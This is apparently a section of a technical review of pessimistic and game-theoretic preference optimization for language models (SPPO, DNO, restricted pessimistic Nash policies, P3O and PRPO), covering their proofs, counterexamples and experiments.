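The χ² penalty adds 1.4 points to SPPO's final score, while the ordinary KL penalty adds 5.7. On ArmoRM, a separate reward model, the χ² version scores slightly below SPPO. The experiment is a poor test of the theory of χPO, which might lead one to expect the opposite result. PairRM is a ready-made model that was not fitted to comparisons of Mistral's responses, so the ratio to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ need not indicate where PairRM errs. Tang and colleagues also estimate the χ² penalty from samples and clip its gradient to keep training stable, which weakens the penalty on the responses whose probability has risen most. Iterative χPO needs no such estimate because its penalty is part of the link function.

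Tang and colleagues' convergence theorem has a gap at the same point. It requires the penalty to curve at least as strongly as the entropy function $\pi\log\pi$, and they state that χ² does. The second derivatives are $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for χ² and $1/\pi$ for the entropy function, so the condition fails wherever the policy gives a response less probability than $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does. Adding a KL term, as χPO does, closes the gap.

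The experiment gives better evidence that unpenalized self-play eventually does harm. Tang and colleagues ran SPPO for nine rounds. Its win rate peaked at 29.17% in the third and fell to 24.47% by the ninth, while the average response became two thirds longer. They attribute the decline to overoptimization, but they don't report PairRM's own scores over the nine rounds, which would be needed to confirm it. Overoptimization is unlikely to explain why the model with KL penalties in both directions was ahead of SPPO by round 3. PairRM ranked that model's responses above SPPO's 57% of the time. If SPPO had lost ground by exploiting PairRM's errors, PairRM should have ranked SPPO's responses higher, so the penalty seems to have made optimization itself work better.

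Tang and colleagues call their setting online, but PairRM stays fixed and no person judges the new responses. The setup therefore resembles offline self-play against a learned preference model, except that nobody controlled or measured how well PairRM's training data covered the responses.

The DNO experiments are not offline. In Rosset and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 Turbo rated new responses in every round, and a 7-billion-parameter model's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 7% to 33%. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, independently reimplemented practical DNO and ran it for three rounds on UltraFeedback prompts, using GPT-4o as the annotator. The win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B Instruct.

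Much of the benefit depended on which pairs the model trained on. In a separate set of runs, each of three changes lowered the result by 6 to 10 points: removing GPT-4o's own responses from the candidates, dropping pairs carried over from earlier rounds, and accepting only pairs in which GPT-4o's response won. Varying the number of sampled responses from one to seven changed the result by at most 2.1 points. When Tsai and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as annotator with a larger open model from the same family as the model being trained, Llama kept 62% of its gain and Mistral kept 82%.

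All of these results come from single runs, and GPT-4o was also the final judge, which probably inflates the scores of models trained on its ratings and responses. The study shows that a direct Nash-style loss can work well when a strong annotator keeps correcting the policy. An offline learner has no such annotator, and practical DNO has no pessimism to make up for that.

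## Restricting the opponent to responses the data cover

Pessimism should keep a policy away from untested responses. Gupta and colleagues show that the max-min-min objective of Ye and colleagues can do the opposite, because the opponent may use untested responses too. They therefore limit the opponent to policies that the data cover. The learned policy then comes close to winning at least half the time against each of those policies, but it has no guarantee against others.

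### A pessimistic policy that favours an untested response

Suppose there are three responses and no KL penalty. Annotators always prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, and every plausible model agrees. Nobody has compared $y_3$ with anything, so a plausible model can give it any win rate against the other two. The lowest plausible win rates of the row response against the column response are:

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
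|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| $y_2$ | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| $y_3$ | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

No single model matches the whole table, because $y_1$ and $y_3$ can't both lose every time to each other. The table still gives the right answer. The opponent does the most damage with a single response, so the model has to be unfavourable in only one column. A policy that gives the responses with probabilities $p_1, p_2, p_3$ therefore guarantees itself a win rate of

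$$\min\Big\{\frac{p_1}{2},\ \ p_1 + \frac{p_2}{2},\ \ \frac{p_3}{2}\Big\}.$$

Always answering $y_1$ guarantees nothing, since $y_3$ might beat it every time. The best choice is $p_1 = p_3 = 1/2$, which guarantees 1/4. This policy answers with $y_3$ half the time, even though no annotator has seen that response.

Let $\gamma$ be the true probability that $y_1$ beats $y_3$. The pessimistic policy answers $y_1$ half the time and $y_3$ the other half, so always answering $y_1$ beats it with probability $1/4 + \gamma/2$. If $y_3$ is nonsense and $\gamma = 1$, that probability is 75%. Gupta and colleagues give $1/2 + \gamma/2$, which must be a slip, because at $\gamma = 1$ it would mean that $y_1$ always beats a policy that answers $y_1$ half the time.

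They also write that the pessimistic policy can be arbitrarily worse than a covered one. Three responses are too few to show this, because the policy still wins 25% of the time against $y_1$. But suppose there are $k$ untested responses. Each ties with itself and might lose to everything else, so the best guarantee comes from spreading the probability evenly over $y_1$ and all $k$ of them. If $y_1$ in fact beats every untested response, the policy's win rate against it is

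$$\frac12\cdot\frac{1}{k+1} = \frac{1}{2(k+1)}.$$

If there are 99 untested responses, the policy gives an untested response 99% of the time and wins 0.5% of its contests with $y_1$. Language models have far more than 99 possible responses that no annotator has read.

A KL penalty weakens the effect without removing it. Suppose $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ assigns $y_3$ a probability of 1% and splits the rest equally between $y_1$ and $y_2$. At $\tau = 0.1$, the pessimistic policy outputs $y_3$ about 11% of the time, compared with about 2% for a learner that assumes $y_3$ ties with the other two.

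### Why scalar-reward pessimism avoids untested responses

With scalar rewards and no opponent, a pessimistic algorithm assigns a low reward to an untested response, so optimizing the policy does not favor it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes this as staying within the data distribution, the opposite of the optimism that drives exploration. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) prove that their scalar-reward algorithm, FREEHAND, competes with any policy that the data cover.

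In the game, the opponent can answer $y_3$, which is untested. Under the least favourable model, $y_3$ beats every response except itself. Only its tie with itself is certain, so the only protection against $y_3$ is to answer $y_3$ too.

The problem can arise without cyclic preferences, although Gupta and colleagues attribute it to them. Suppose every plausible model satisfies Bradley–Terry, with a very large reward gap between $y_1$ and $y_2$ and no information about $r(y_3)$. The least favourable model makes $r(y_3)$ enormous when the opponent answers $y_3$ and tiny when the opponent answers $y_1$. The worst-case payoffs, and therefore the policy, are the same as before, so the cause is the unrestricted opponent. Cycles matter because they make it hard to remove such an opponent, whereas SPAC needs none under Bradley–Terry.

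The example doesn't contradict the earlier guarantees, because they require unilateral coverage and no policy satisfies it here. The data contain nothing about $y_3$. The softer condition in *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023), which resembles the later one by Ye and colleagues, doesn't help either, because the opponent that looks strongest answers with $y_3$.

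Later theory, including *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) and *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026), still treats broad coverage as necessary for finding a Nash policy. If the learner can't identify the Nash policy from the data, it needs a different target.

### The covered policy set

Gupta and colleagues define a covered policy set $\Pi_C$. For any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ in the set, and any two plausible models $Q_1$ and $Q_2$,

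$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\pi'}\big[(Q_1 - Q_2)^2\big]\ \le\ C\cdot \mathbb E_{y,y'\sim\pi_{\text{data}}}\big[(Q_1 - Q_2)^2\big],$$

where both models predict whether $y$ beats $y'$. Plausible models that nearly agree on the data must also nearly agree on contests between covered policies. Their plausible models are those whose average log-likelihood on the data is within a fixed margin of the best.

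The set can include any policy that makes no response more than $\sqrt C$ times as likely as $\pi_{\text{data}}$ does. With $C = 100$, a policy can make a response up to ten times as likely, which is a small change for long texts. Generalization can make the set much larger. If every plausible model predicts preferences from a few features, such as accuracy and length, and the data vary enough in those features, the set can include a policy that writes sentences that never occur in the data.

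The definition restricts pairs of policies, so more than one set can satisfy it. In the three-response example, a set containing only the policy that always answers $y_3$ satisfies it, because $y_3$ ties with itself under every model. Gupta and colleagues intend the set to include $\pi_{\text{data}}$, which excludes this case. Even then, two policies might each be allowed in a set with $\pi_{\text{data}}$ but not with each other, so the learner has to choose one set.

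The restricted pessimistic Nash policy is

$$\pi_{\text{rp}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\pi'\in\Pi_C}\ \min_{Q\in\widehat{\mathcal P}}\ J_Q(\pi,\pi').$$

In the example, the restriction removes the $y_3$ column from the table. The guaranteed win rate becomes the smaller of $p_1/2$ and $p_1 + p_2/2$, and the policy always answers $y_1$, even if more untested responses are added.

Only the opponent is restricted to covered responses. The learner may still choose an untested response, but it will do so only if the plausible models all predict that the response does well against covered ones, which they can do only by generalizing.

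### The guarantee and its proof

Lemma 3.2 of Gupta and colleagues states that, for every covered policy $\pi$,

$$P(\pi_{\text{rp}} \succ \pi)\ \ge\ \frac12 - 2\sqrt{C\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest average absolute difference between two plausible models on pairs of responses from $\pi_{\text{data}}$. The lemma assumes that the true model is plausible and that $C \ge 1$.

The proof in their appendix follows the same pattern as the one for the unrestricted algorithm. Write $\underline P(\pi,\pi')$ for the lowest plausible win rate of $\pi$ against $\pi'$. Let $\pi_{\text{r}}$ be the Nash policy of the true game when both players must stay in the covered set, and let $\tilde\pi$ be the covered opponent that makes $\underline P(\pi_{\text{r}}, \cdot)$ smallest. Then

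$$P(\pi_{\text{rp}} \succ \pi)\ \ge\ \underline P(\pi_{\text{rp}}, \pi)\ \ge\ \underline P(\pi_{\text{r}}, \tilde\pi)\ \ge\ P(\pi_{\text{r}} \succ \tilde\pi) - \text{error}\ \ge\ \tfrac12 - \text{error}.$$

The first two steps hold for the same reasons as before. The last holds because no covered opponent beats $\pi_{\text{r}}$ more than half the time. Both $\pi_{\text{r}}$ and $\tilde\pi$ are covered, so the definition of the set bounds the remaining error:

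$$\text{error}\ \le\ \max_{Q\in\widehat{\mathcal P}} \sqrt{C\cdot\mathbb E_{y,y'\sim\pi_{\text{data}}}\big[(P-Q)^2\big]}.$$

The published proof has a minimum over plausible models here, which must be a misprint because the minimum is zero when the true model is plausible. Correcting it does not change the final bound.

The proof also needs the covered set to be convex, meaning that a random mixture of two covered policies is also covered. The coverage inequality still holds for a mixture because both of its sides are averages. But the class of policies the learner can represent must also contain these mixtures, and Gupta and colleagues mention this only inside the proof.

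Without convexity, the lemma can fail even when the learner knows the preferences exactly, so that $\varepsilon = 0$. Suppose the preferences come from the three-annotator cycle of Munos and colleagues, and only policies that always give the same response are allowed. The lemma would imply that the learned policy has a win rate of at least 1/2 against all three policies, but each of them loses to one of the others two times in three. A neural network usually can't represent the exact mixture of two other networks of the same size, so the learner would have to store both to use their mixture.

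The KL penalty is missing from the proof too. The objective contains it, whereas the lemma concerns plain win rates and so applies only when $\tau = 0$. Repeating the argument with the penalty gives

$$P(\pi_{\text{rp}} \succ \pi)\ \ge\ \tfrac12 - \text{error} - \tau\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{rp}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

As in the ordinary preference game, a rival can gain an extra advantage by moving further from the reference.

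### How much data the guarantee needs

The lemma says nothing once $C\varepsilon$ reaches 1/16, because the promised win rate is then zero. Even for moderate $C$, a useful promise needs very close agreement among the plausible models:

| $C$ | Largest increase in a response's probability | $\varepsilon$ below which the lemma says anything | $\varepsilon$ needed for a 40% win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
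| 1 | none | 0.0625 | 0.0025 |
| 4 | 2 times | 0.0156 | 0.000625 |
| 100 | 10 times | 0.000625 | 0.000025 |

The second column applies if the learner relies on probability ratios alone. In the last row, plausible models may differ by an average of only 0.0025 percentage points.

Part of this severity comes from a factor of 2 that Gupta and colleagues introduce at the end of their proof, when they convert the squared error into an absolute one through two other distance measures. Two probabilities differ by at most 1, so the square of their difference is never larger than the difference, and the error is at most $\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$. Every value of $\varepsilon$ in the table can therefore be four times as large.

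Keeping the squared error gives a still better bound for the same restricted policy. In the plausible set of Ye and colleagues, with $L = 16.8$ and $n$ comparisons, two models can have a root-mean-square difference on the data of up to $2\sqrt{L/n}$. Their average absolute difference can be equally large, so the printed bound shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$, while the bound with the squared error shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$. If we ignore the difference between the sample and the whole population, a 40% guarantee at $C = 100$ would take more than 100 billion comparisons with the printed bound and about 670,000 with the squared error.

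The learner must choose $C$ before training. A larger $C$ extends the guarantee to more opponents but weakens it against all of them, including those close to the data. SPAC's guarantee for scalar rewards is more flexible because each target policy has its own coverage constant and the algorithm doesn't need to know which policies are covered.

### What the restriction gives up

The restricted policy has no protection against opponents outside the covered set. In the three-response example, it always answers $y_1$, so it loses every contest with $y_3$ if $y_3$ is better. The unrestricted policy would win at least 25% of its contests against any opponent.

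The restriction therefore doesn't overcome the impossibility result in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. In the two games behind that result, an even mixture of $y_1$ and $y_2$ satisfies the restricted guarantee perfectly but still loses to the uncovered $y_4$ most of the time.

This still looks like a good trade-off for offline alignment. A developer usually wants a model that improves on what the data show to be possible, not one that gives untested answers in case a rival does the same. The trade-off is less attractive if the model will compete with systems whose answers look nothing like the training data. Gupta and colleagues compare their result with pessimism for scalar rewards, which also competes only with policies the data cover. But an uncovered response that beats the policy matters more in a game, because the original aim was a policy that nothing beats.

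### A test with three responses

Gupta and colleagues tested the idea on small games with three responses. The data policy gives $y_3$ between 0% and 20% of the time and divides the rest equally between $y_1$ and $y_2$. In each run they sampled 500 pairs and drew a winner for each from the true preferences. At a rate of 1%, only about ten of the 500 pairs match $y_3$ with another response. They built nine games in which $y_3$ has a different share of the Nash policy, including these five:

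| Share of $y_3$ in the Nash policy | $y_1$ beats $y_2$ | $y_2$ beats $y_3$ | $y_3$ beats $y_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 55% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| 50% | 75% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 80% | 90% | 55% | 55% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

They compared three policies: the Nash policy of the estimated preferences without pessimism, the pessimistic policy with an unrestricted opponent, and a version with a restricted opponent. They found each policy by brute force, trying 11 values for every probability and every uncertain preference, and averaged the results over ten random seeds.

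The restricted version did consistently well. Its advantage was clearest when $y_3$ had a small share of the Nash policy and was very rare in the data. In those games, the restriction kept the policy from relying too much on $y_3$. When $y_3$ had a large share, the method without pessimism could weight it correctly from a few comparisons and perform strongly. Gupta and colleagues therefore recommend the restricted version as a safe default when the true preferences are unknown, not as the best method in every game.

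The experiment shows little about how much harm ignoring a good response does. In the game where $y_3$ has an 80% share, always answering $y_1$ loses to $y_3$ only 55% of the time. In the game where $y_3$ has the whole share, always answering $y_1$ is also a Nash policy. Ignoring $y_3$ does the most harm in the game where its share is smallest, because $y_3$ beats $y_1$ about three times in four there.

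The scoring matches the aim of the restricted method, but it doesn't measure this drawback. Each policy's score is its lowest win rate against the covered responses, and a response with a probability below 5% doesn't count as covered. When $y_3$ is below that threshold, a policy can lose to it badly without any effect on its score.

Two other choices make the results hard to generalize to real data. Gupta and colleagues used the true preferences to make the plausible set just wide enough to contain them, which no practitioner could do. They also replaced the covered set with a KL penalty that pulls the opponent toward a blend of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_{\text{data}}$, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on their log-probabilities. This penalty excludes responses that are absent from the data but barely discourages the opponent from using rare ones. If $\pi_{\text{data}}$ never gives $y_3$, the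 blend gives it zero probability and the opponent can't use it, but if $\pi_{\text{data}}$ gives it 1% of the time, the blend gives it about 25%, compared with 33% under the uniform $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ alone.

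## P3O and PRPO: training a policy against a shifting preference model

Brute-force search can solve the restricted game for three responses but not for text. Gupta and colleagues therefore developed Pessimistic Preference-based Policy Optimization (P3O), which trains two networks against each other. The policy learns to win comparisons, while the preference model that decides them learns to rate the policy's responses lower. A penalty keeps the preference model close to its original fit to the annotators' choices. Deriving P3O takes a series of approximations, so the guarantee for the restricted policy no longer holds.

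### A penalty in place of the covered set

Checking whether a neural network belongs to the covered set is impractical, because the definition involves every other policy in the set and every plausible preference model. P3O drops the constraint and adds a KL penalty that pulls the opponent toward the data policy:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{Q\in\widehat{\mathcal P}}\ \min_{\pi'}\ \Big\{ Q(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + (1-\alpha)\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \alpha\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{data}}) \Big\}.$$

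The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the opponent's penalty refers to the data policy. When $\alpha = 0$, the game is the original pessimistic one, with no extra restriction on the opponent.

Up to a constant, the opponent's two penalties equal $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{mix}})$, where $\pi_{\text{mix}}$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{data}}^{\alpha}$. For a fixed policy and preference model, the strongest opponent then has a closed form:

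$$\pi'(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{mix}}(y)\,\exp\big(-Q(\pi \succ y)/\tau\big).$$

This opponent favours responses that beat $\pi$. Substituting it into the payoff cancels the win rate and leaves the logarithmic term of the unrestricted game, with $\pi_{\text{mix}}$ in place of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{Q\in\widehat{\mathcal P}}\ \Big\{-\tau\log \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{mix}}}\big[\exp(-Q(\pi \succ y)/\tau)\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}.$$

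Lemma 4.1 of Gupta and colleagues omits the $\tau$ before the logarithm, although their appendix includes it. Taken literally, the lemma would make the policy's KL penalty too weak by a factor of $\tau$, or 100,000 times too weak at the $\tau = 10^{-5}$ used in their experiments. The slip doesn't affect the final algorithm, because they later rescale the objective and treat its weights as free hyperparameters.

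The logarithmic term is a soft minimum of the policy's win rates. Suppose a policy wins 60% of the time against almost every response, but only 10% of the time against one that $\pi_{\text{mix}}$ produces once in a million samples. The term equals 0.60 at $\tau = 0.1$, 0.24 at $\tau = 0.01$ and 0.10 at $\tau = 10^{-5}$. At the last value, the penalty no longer restrains the opponent, because choosing even a response with a log-probability of −300 would lower its payoff by only 0.003.

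### An average of past policies as the opponent

The soft minimum is hard to optimize from samples. The logarithm of a small sample's average is a biased estimate of the logarithm of the true average, and the responses that matter most may never appear in the sample. Gupta and colleagues therefore use a standard variational bound. For any fixed opponent $\nu$,

$$-\tau\log \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{mix}}}\big[\exp(-Q(\pi \succ y)/\tau)\big]\ \le\ Q(\pi \succ \nu) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\pi_{\text{mix}}).$$

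They print the last term with the wrong sign, but this has no effect on training because the term contains neither $\pi$ nor $Q$.

The right-hand side is the payoff against $\nu$ from before the step that solves for the strongest opponent. The bound therefore undoes the closed form, and in practice the two steps replace the strongest opponent with a chosen one.

The strongest opponent holds the policy to its lowest payoff, so the replacement gives an upper bound on the quantity that the policy should maximize. Unlike raising a lower bound, raising an upper bound doesn't guarantee a good policy. In the three-annotator cycle, a policy that always answers $y_3$ wins two times in three against an opponent that always answers $y_1$, but only one time in three against one that always answers $y_2$. This policy would therefore score highly under the bound if the opponent were badly chosen.

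The bound is tight when $\nu$ is the strongest opponent. For a fixed preference model, the Nash policy is its own strongest opponent, which suggests using earlier versions of the policy. P3O uses an exponential moving average,

$$\bar\pi_{t+1} = \gamma\,\pi_t + (1-\gamma)\,\bar\pi_t,$$

with $\gamma = 0.0025$, so the opponent mostly reflects the last several hundred updates. If $\alpha$ is positive, the opponent is a blend of $\bar\pi_t$ and $\pi_{\text{data}}$.

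Self-play relies on a symmetry that pessimism breaks, so a pessimistic policy isn't necessarily its own strongest opponent. Gupta and colleagues don't prove that P3O converges, and Lemma 3.2 doesn't apply to the policy P3O returns.

One advantage of the moving average over the exact objective is that it removes most of the incentive to give untested responses, even at $\alpha = 0$. In the earlier counterexample, the pessimistic policy gave an untested response half the time because its opponent might do the same. An opponent made from past policies rarely gives such a response if $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ rarely does, unless the policy itself has started to.

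### A penalty in place of the plausible set

The last approximation replaces the plausible set with a penalty. While the policy tries to raise its win rate against $\bar\pi$, the preference model tries to minimize

$$Q(\pi \succ \bar\pi) + \lambda\,\mathbb E_{y,y'\sim\pi_{\text{data}}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat P(y \succ y')\,\|\,Q(y \succ y')\big)\Big].$$

The KL divergence here is between two win probabilities, and it equals the extra log-loss that $Q$ would have if the labels came from $\hat P$. The penalty therefore approximates the likelihood constraint without reusing the annotators' labels. At $\lambda = 32$, lowering a prediction from 0.70 to 0.60 on every pair in the data would add 0.69 to the penalty, while the payoff could fall by at most 0.10. Lowering predictions only on pairs that $\pi_{\text{data}}$ never produces adds nothing to the penalty.

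Gupta and colleagues print a minus sign before $\lambda$, even though the preference model is trained to minimize the objective. Implementing the formula as printed would push the preference model away from the data.

Like SPAC's preference loss, the penalty is an average, so it doesn't grow stronger with more comparisons. The practitioner has to account for the amount of data when choosing $\lambda$. Gupta and colleagues chose it by trying several values and comparing the resulting policies.

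### One training iteration and its memory cost

With $\alpha = 0$, each iteration consists of five steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts, then sample a response $y$ to each from the policy $\pi_t$ and a response $y'$ from the average $\bar\pi_t$.
2. Compute $Q_t(y \succ y' \mid x)$ with the current preference model.
3. Make $y$ more likely if it scores well and less likely if it scores badly. In the form used by Munos and colleagues, the update is $\nabla\log\pi_t(y \mid x)$ multiplied by $Q_t(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac12 - \tau\log\frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$.
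4. Update the preference model to lower $Q_t(y \succ y' \mid x)$, while penalizing its distance from $\hat P$ on pairs of typical responses. The published algorithm samples these pairs from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as a substitute for $\pi_{\text{data}}$.
5. Move $\bar\pi_t$ slightly toward $\pi_t$.

Munos and colleagues average the network weights of past policies to avoid storing each one, and a practical version of P3O would presumably do the same. They warn that the averaged network may not behave like a mixture of those policies.

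A direct implementation of P3O keeps five networks in memory: the policy, its moving average, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the changing preference model and the frozen $\hat P$. The policy and the changing preference model also need gradients and optimizer states. DPO needs two networks and trains one. If every network has 8 billion parameters, P3O holds 40 billion parameters and trains 16 billion, while DPO holds 16 billion and trains 8 billion. Computing the predictions of $\hat P$ in advance on a fixed set of pairs would remove one network, but the changing preference model would still need training throughout.

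A positive $\alpha$ requires a sixth network to represent $\pi_{\text{data}}$. It also makes the opponent hard to sample, because multiplying two policies' probabilities for whole responses doesn't give a simple rule for the next token. Munos and colleagues handle a similar blend by mixing the two models' next-token probabilities, which gives a different distribution over complete responses.

### Why the pessimism can fade

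As the policy settles, its moving average approaches it. The policy is then effectively playing against itself, so the preference model can no longer lower the policy's payoff.

A case with two responses shows what happens next. Let $b$ be the policy's probability of answering B instead of A, $\bar b$ the average's probability of answering B, and $q$ the current estimate of how often B beats A. The policy's win rate against the average is

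$$\tfrac12 + (b - \bar b)\big(q - \tfrac12\big).$$

Suppose first that the annotators never saw B. No penalty applies to $q$, so with step size $\eta$ each update changes it by $-\eta(b - \bar b)$. The average changes by $\gamma(b - \bar b)$ at the same time. Adding up the updates gives

$$q_T = q_0 - \frac{\eta}{\gamma}\,(\bar b_T - \bar b_0).$$

The estimate falls in proportion to how much more often the average answers B than it did at the start. Suppose $\hat P$ wrongly gives B a 70% chance of winning, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ answers B 1% of the time. With $\eta/\gamma = 10$, the estimate reaches 50% when the average answers B 3% of the time. B then has no advantage, so the policy stops moving toward it. This protection is useful, but it depends on $\eta/\gamma$, the ratio of two step sizes. With $\eta/\gamma = 1$, the estimate would not reach 50% until the average answered B 21% of the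 time.

Now suppose the data contain a few comparisons between A and B, and B wins a misleading 70% of them. The penalty pulls $q$ back toward 0.70 as the policy slows down, so the policy starts moving toward B again. Without a strong KL penalty on the policy, the policy ends up always answering B, as it would have without pessimism. The adversary delays this mistake, and does so for longer if the pair is rare in the data.

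The exact objective doesn't have this problem, because its opponent can stay different from the policy. A neural network uses the same weights for all responses, so it won't follow the two formulas exactly, but comparing the policy with itself cancels the payoff in the same way. P3O may therefore depend on stopping training before the pessimism fades.

### PRPO: the scalar-reward version

Pessimistic Reward-based Policy Optimization (PRPO) replaces the pairwise preference model with a Bradley–Terry model, so the adversary is a reward function. Everything else stays the same. PRPO therefore can't represent cyclic preferences, but it can start from an ordinary reward model.

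PRPO resembles SPAC, but it trains the reward as a separate network, compares the policy with its own recent average instead of with the dataset, and optimizes the win rate instead of a difference in rewards. Gupta and colleagues note that replacing the win probability with its log-odds would turn the payoff into a difference in rewards. Several earlier pessimistic methods use this form with a fixed opponent.

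### Tests on summaries and dialogue

Gupta and colleagues tested both algorithms on two tasks. For TL;DR summarization, they trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model using preference and reward models with 3 billion parameters. For Anthropic's Helpfulness dataset, where the task is to write an assistant's next reply, all the networks were 8-billion-parameter PaLM models. Gemini 1.5 Flash judged the results, comparing each pair of responses once in each order to reduce any bias toward the one shown first.

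The baselines were DPO, REINFORCE and Nash-EMA. REINFORCE is a basic policy-gradient method, used here to maximize a fixed learned reward. Nash-EMA, introduced by Munos and colleagues, trains a policy against its own moving average under a fixed preference model. P3O reduces to Nash-EMA when $\alpha = 0$ and $\lambda$ is so large that the preference model cannot change.

The table gives the percentage of comparisons that P3O and PRPO won. The "best" rows use each method's checkpoint with the highest win rate over $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the last two rows come from a judge told to avoid overly verbose replies.

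| Task and checkpoint | Method | Against DPO | Against REINFORCE | Against Nash-EMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, best | P3O | 65 | 63 | 66 |
| Summarization, best | PRPO | 60 | 58 | 58 |
| Summarization, final | P3O | 72 | 65 | 70 |
| Summarization, final | PRPO | 67 | 58 | 61 |
| Helpfulness, best | P3O | 69 | 54 | 33 |
| Helpfulness, best | PRPO | 62 | 46 | 24 |
| Helpfulness, best, concise judge | P3O | 60 | 60 | 59 |
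| Helpfulness, best, concise judge | PRPO | 59 | 59 | 58 |

P3O also beat PRPO, 53% to 47% on summarization and 59% to 41% on helpfulness. Gupta and colleagues see this as an advantage of general preference models. The preference model could also have been more accurate, because a pairwise model and a reward model trained on the same comparisons can differ in accuracy even when the preferences contain no cycles. In similar TL;DR experiments by Munos and colleagues, a 3-billion-parameter preference model agreed with about 78% of human choices on a test set, and a reward model of the same size agreed with about 76%.

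The summarization runs show overoptimization. Win rates under the learned models rose steadily for every method, and REINFORCE scored higher on this measure than the pessimistic methods, but Gemini ranked P3O and PRPO higher. When Gupta and colleagues lowered REINFORCE's $\tau$ to 0.01 or 0.001, its training score stayed close to 100% while its rating from Gemini kept falling. P3O and PRPO used $\tau = 10^{-5}$ and did not decline over 20,000 steps.

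Nash-EMA is the most informative baseline on this task because it has the same kind of opponent as P3O but no adversarial preference model. Its $\tau$ came from a sweep that included $10^{-5}$, so P3O's 66% win rate isn't simply the result of a weaker KL penalty. The comparison is good evidence that letting the preference model shift helped.

The comparison doesn't establish that P3O is better than non-pessimistic game methods in general, because Gupta and colleagues included Nash-EMA but not Nash-MD. When Munos and colleagues tested both on TL;DR with PaLM 2 Large as the judge, the best version of Nash-MD, whose opponent blends the current policy with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, won 60% of the time against a conventional reward-trained model. The latest policies from two Nash-EMA runs won 47% and 32% of the time against the same model.

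P3O also had more settings to tune on this task. Besides seven values of $\lambda$, the paper lists two learning rates for the preference model and five values of $\alpha$, while the baselines had seven values of $\tau$. The paper uses Gemini's ratings to choose the baselines' settings and every method's best checkpoint, then uses Gemini again for the final comparison. The confidence bands on the learning curves reflect uncertainty in the evaluation, not variation between training runs.

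### Length, lists and the loss to Nash-EMA

The methods produced noticeably different styles. On summarization, DPO, REINFORCE and Nash-EMA produced longer summaries, while those from P3O and PRPO settled near the average length of the summaries annotators preferred. On helpfulness, responses from REINFORCE and Nash-EMA were about 40–50% longer than those from the pessimistic methods. REINFORCE formatted nearly every reply as a list, and Nash-EMA did so more than half the time. P3O and PRPO used lists at a rate closer to that in the data.

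Gupta and colleagues argue that P3O lost to Nash-EMA on helpfulness because Gemini, the judge, shared the learned preference model's bias toward long replies and lists, which Nash-EMA exploited. When they instructed Gemini to prefer replies that were helpful but not overly verbose, P3O's win rate against Nash-EMA rose from 33% to 59%.

That change shows length influenced the verdict, and some published replies support the explanation. When a user says thank you for a link to lake photos, P3O answers, "You're welcome. I'm glad I could help," while Nash-EMA writes a paragraph about the Caspian Sea. REINFORCE tells a user who has only asked about healthy lunches, "You are correct." Gupta and colleagues selected these examples by hand, so they show what the failures look like but not how common they are.

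But length can't be the whole explanation. REINFORCE's replies were about as long as Nash-EMA's and contained even more lists, yet Nash-EMA beat REINFORCE 71% of the time under the original judge. P3O also beat REINFORCE, even though its replies were shorter. Nash-EMA's replies must have differed in some other way that raised their win rate with Gemini. That difference might be a real improvement in helpfulness or another bias that Gemini shares with the learned model.

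Judging for concision also changes the task after training. Nash-EMA wasn't trained to keep its answers short, and its settings and checkpoint were chosen using evaluations that didn't call for brevity. The second evaluation shows that P3O's style suits a judge that favors concise answers, but not that the original verdict was wrong. Human ratings of the same replies could help settle the question, but Gupta and colleagues report no human evaluation.

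The summarization judge's instructions described a rater who prefers "very short and high quality summaries," which favours P3O's output. In one example, a woman who had a baby a year ago asks why running now hurts her pelvis and knees. P3O's summary mentions the pain but leaves out the baby, while Nash-EMA's longer summary includes it. A judge without this instruction might value that detail more. P3O's clearest wins over Nash-EMA come from judges asked to favour short answers, and no summarization test uses a neutral prompt to separate quality from length.

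A smaller comparison that doesn't involve Nash-EMA also favors P3O. Gupta and colleagues tested it against PDPO, an earlier pessimistic version of DPO. At the final checkpoints, P3O won 67% of the time on summarization and 76% on helpfulness. With the concise judge, however, its win rate on helpfulness was only 55% at the best checkpoints, so the margin depends heavily on the judge's instructions even between two pessimistic methods.

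### Distance from the reference policy

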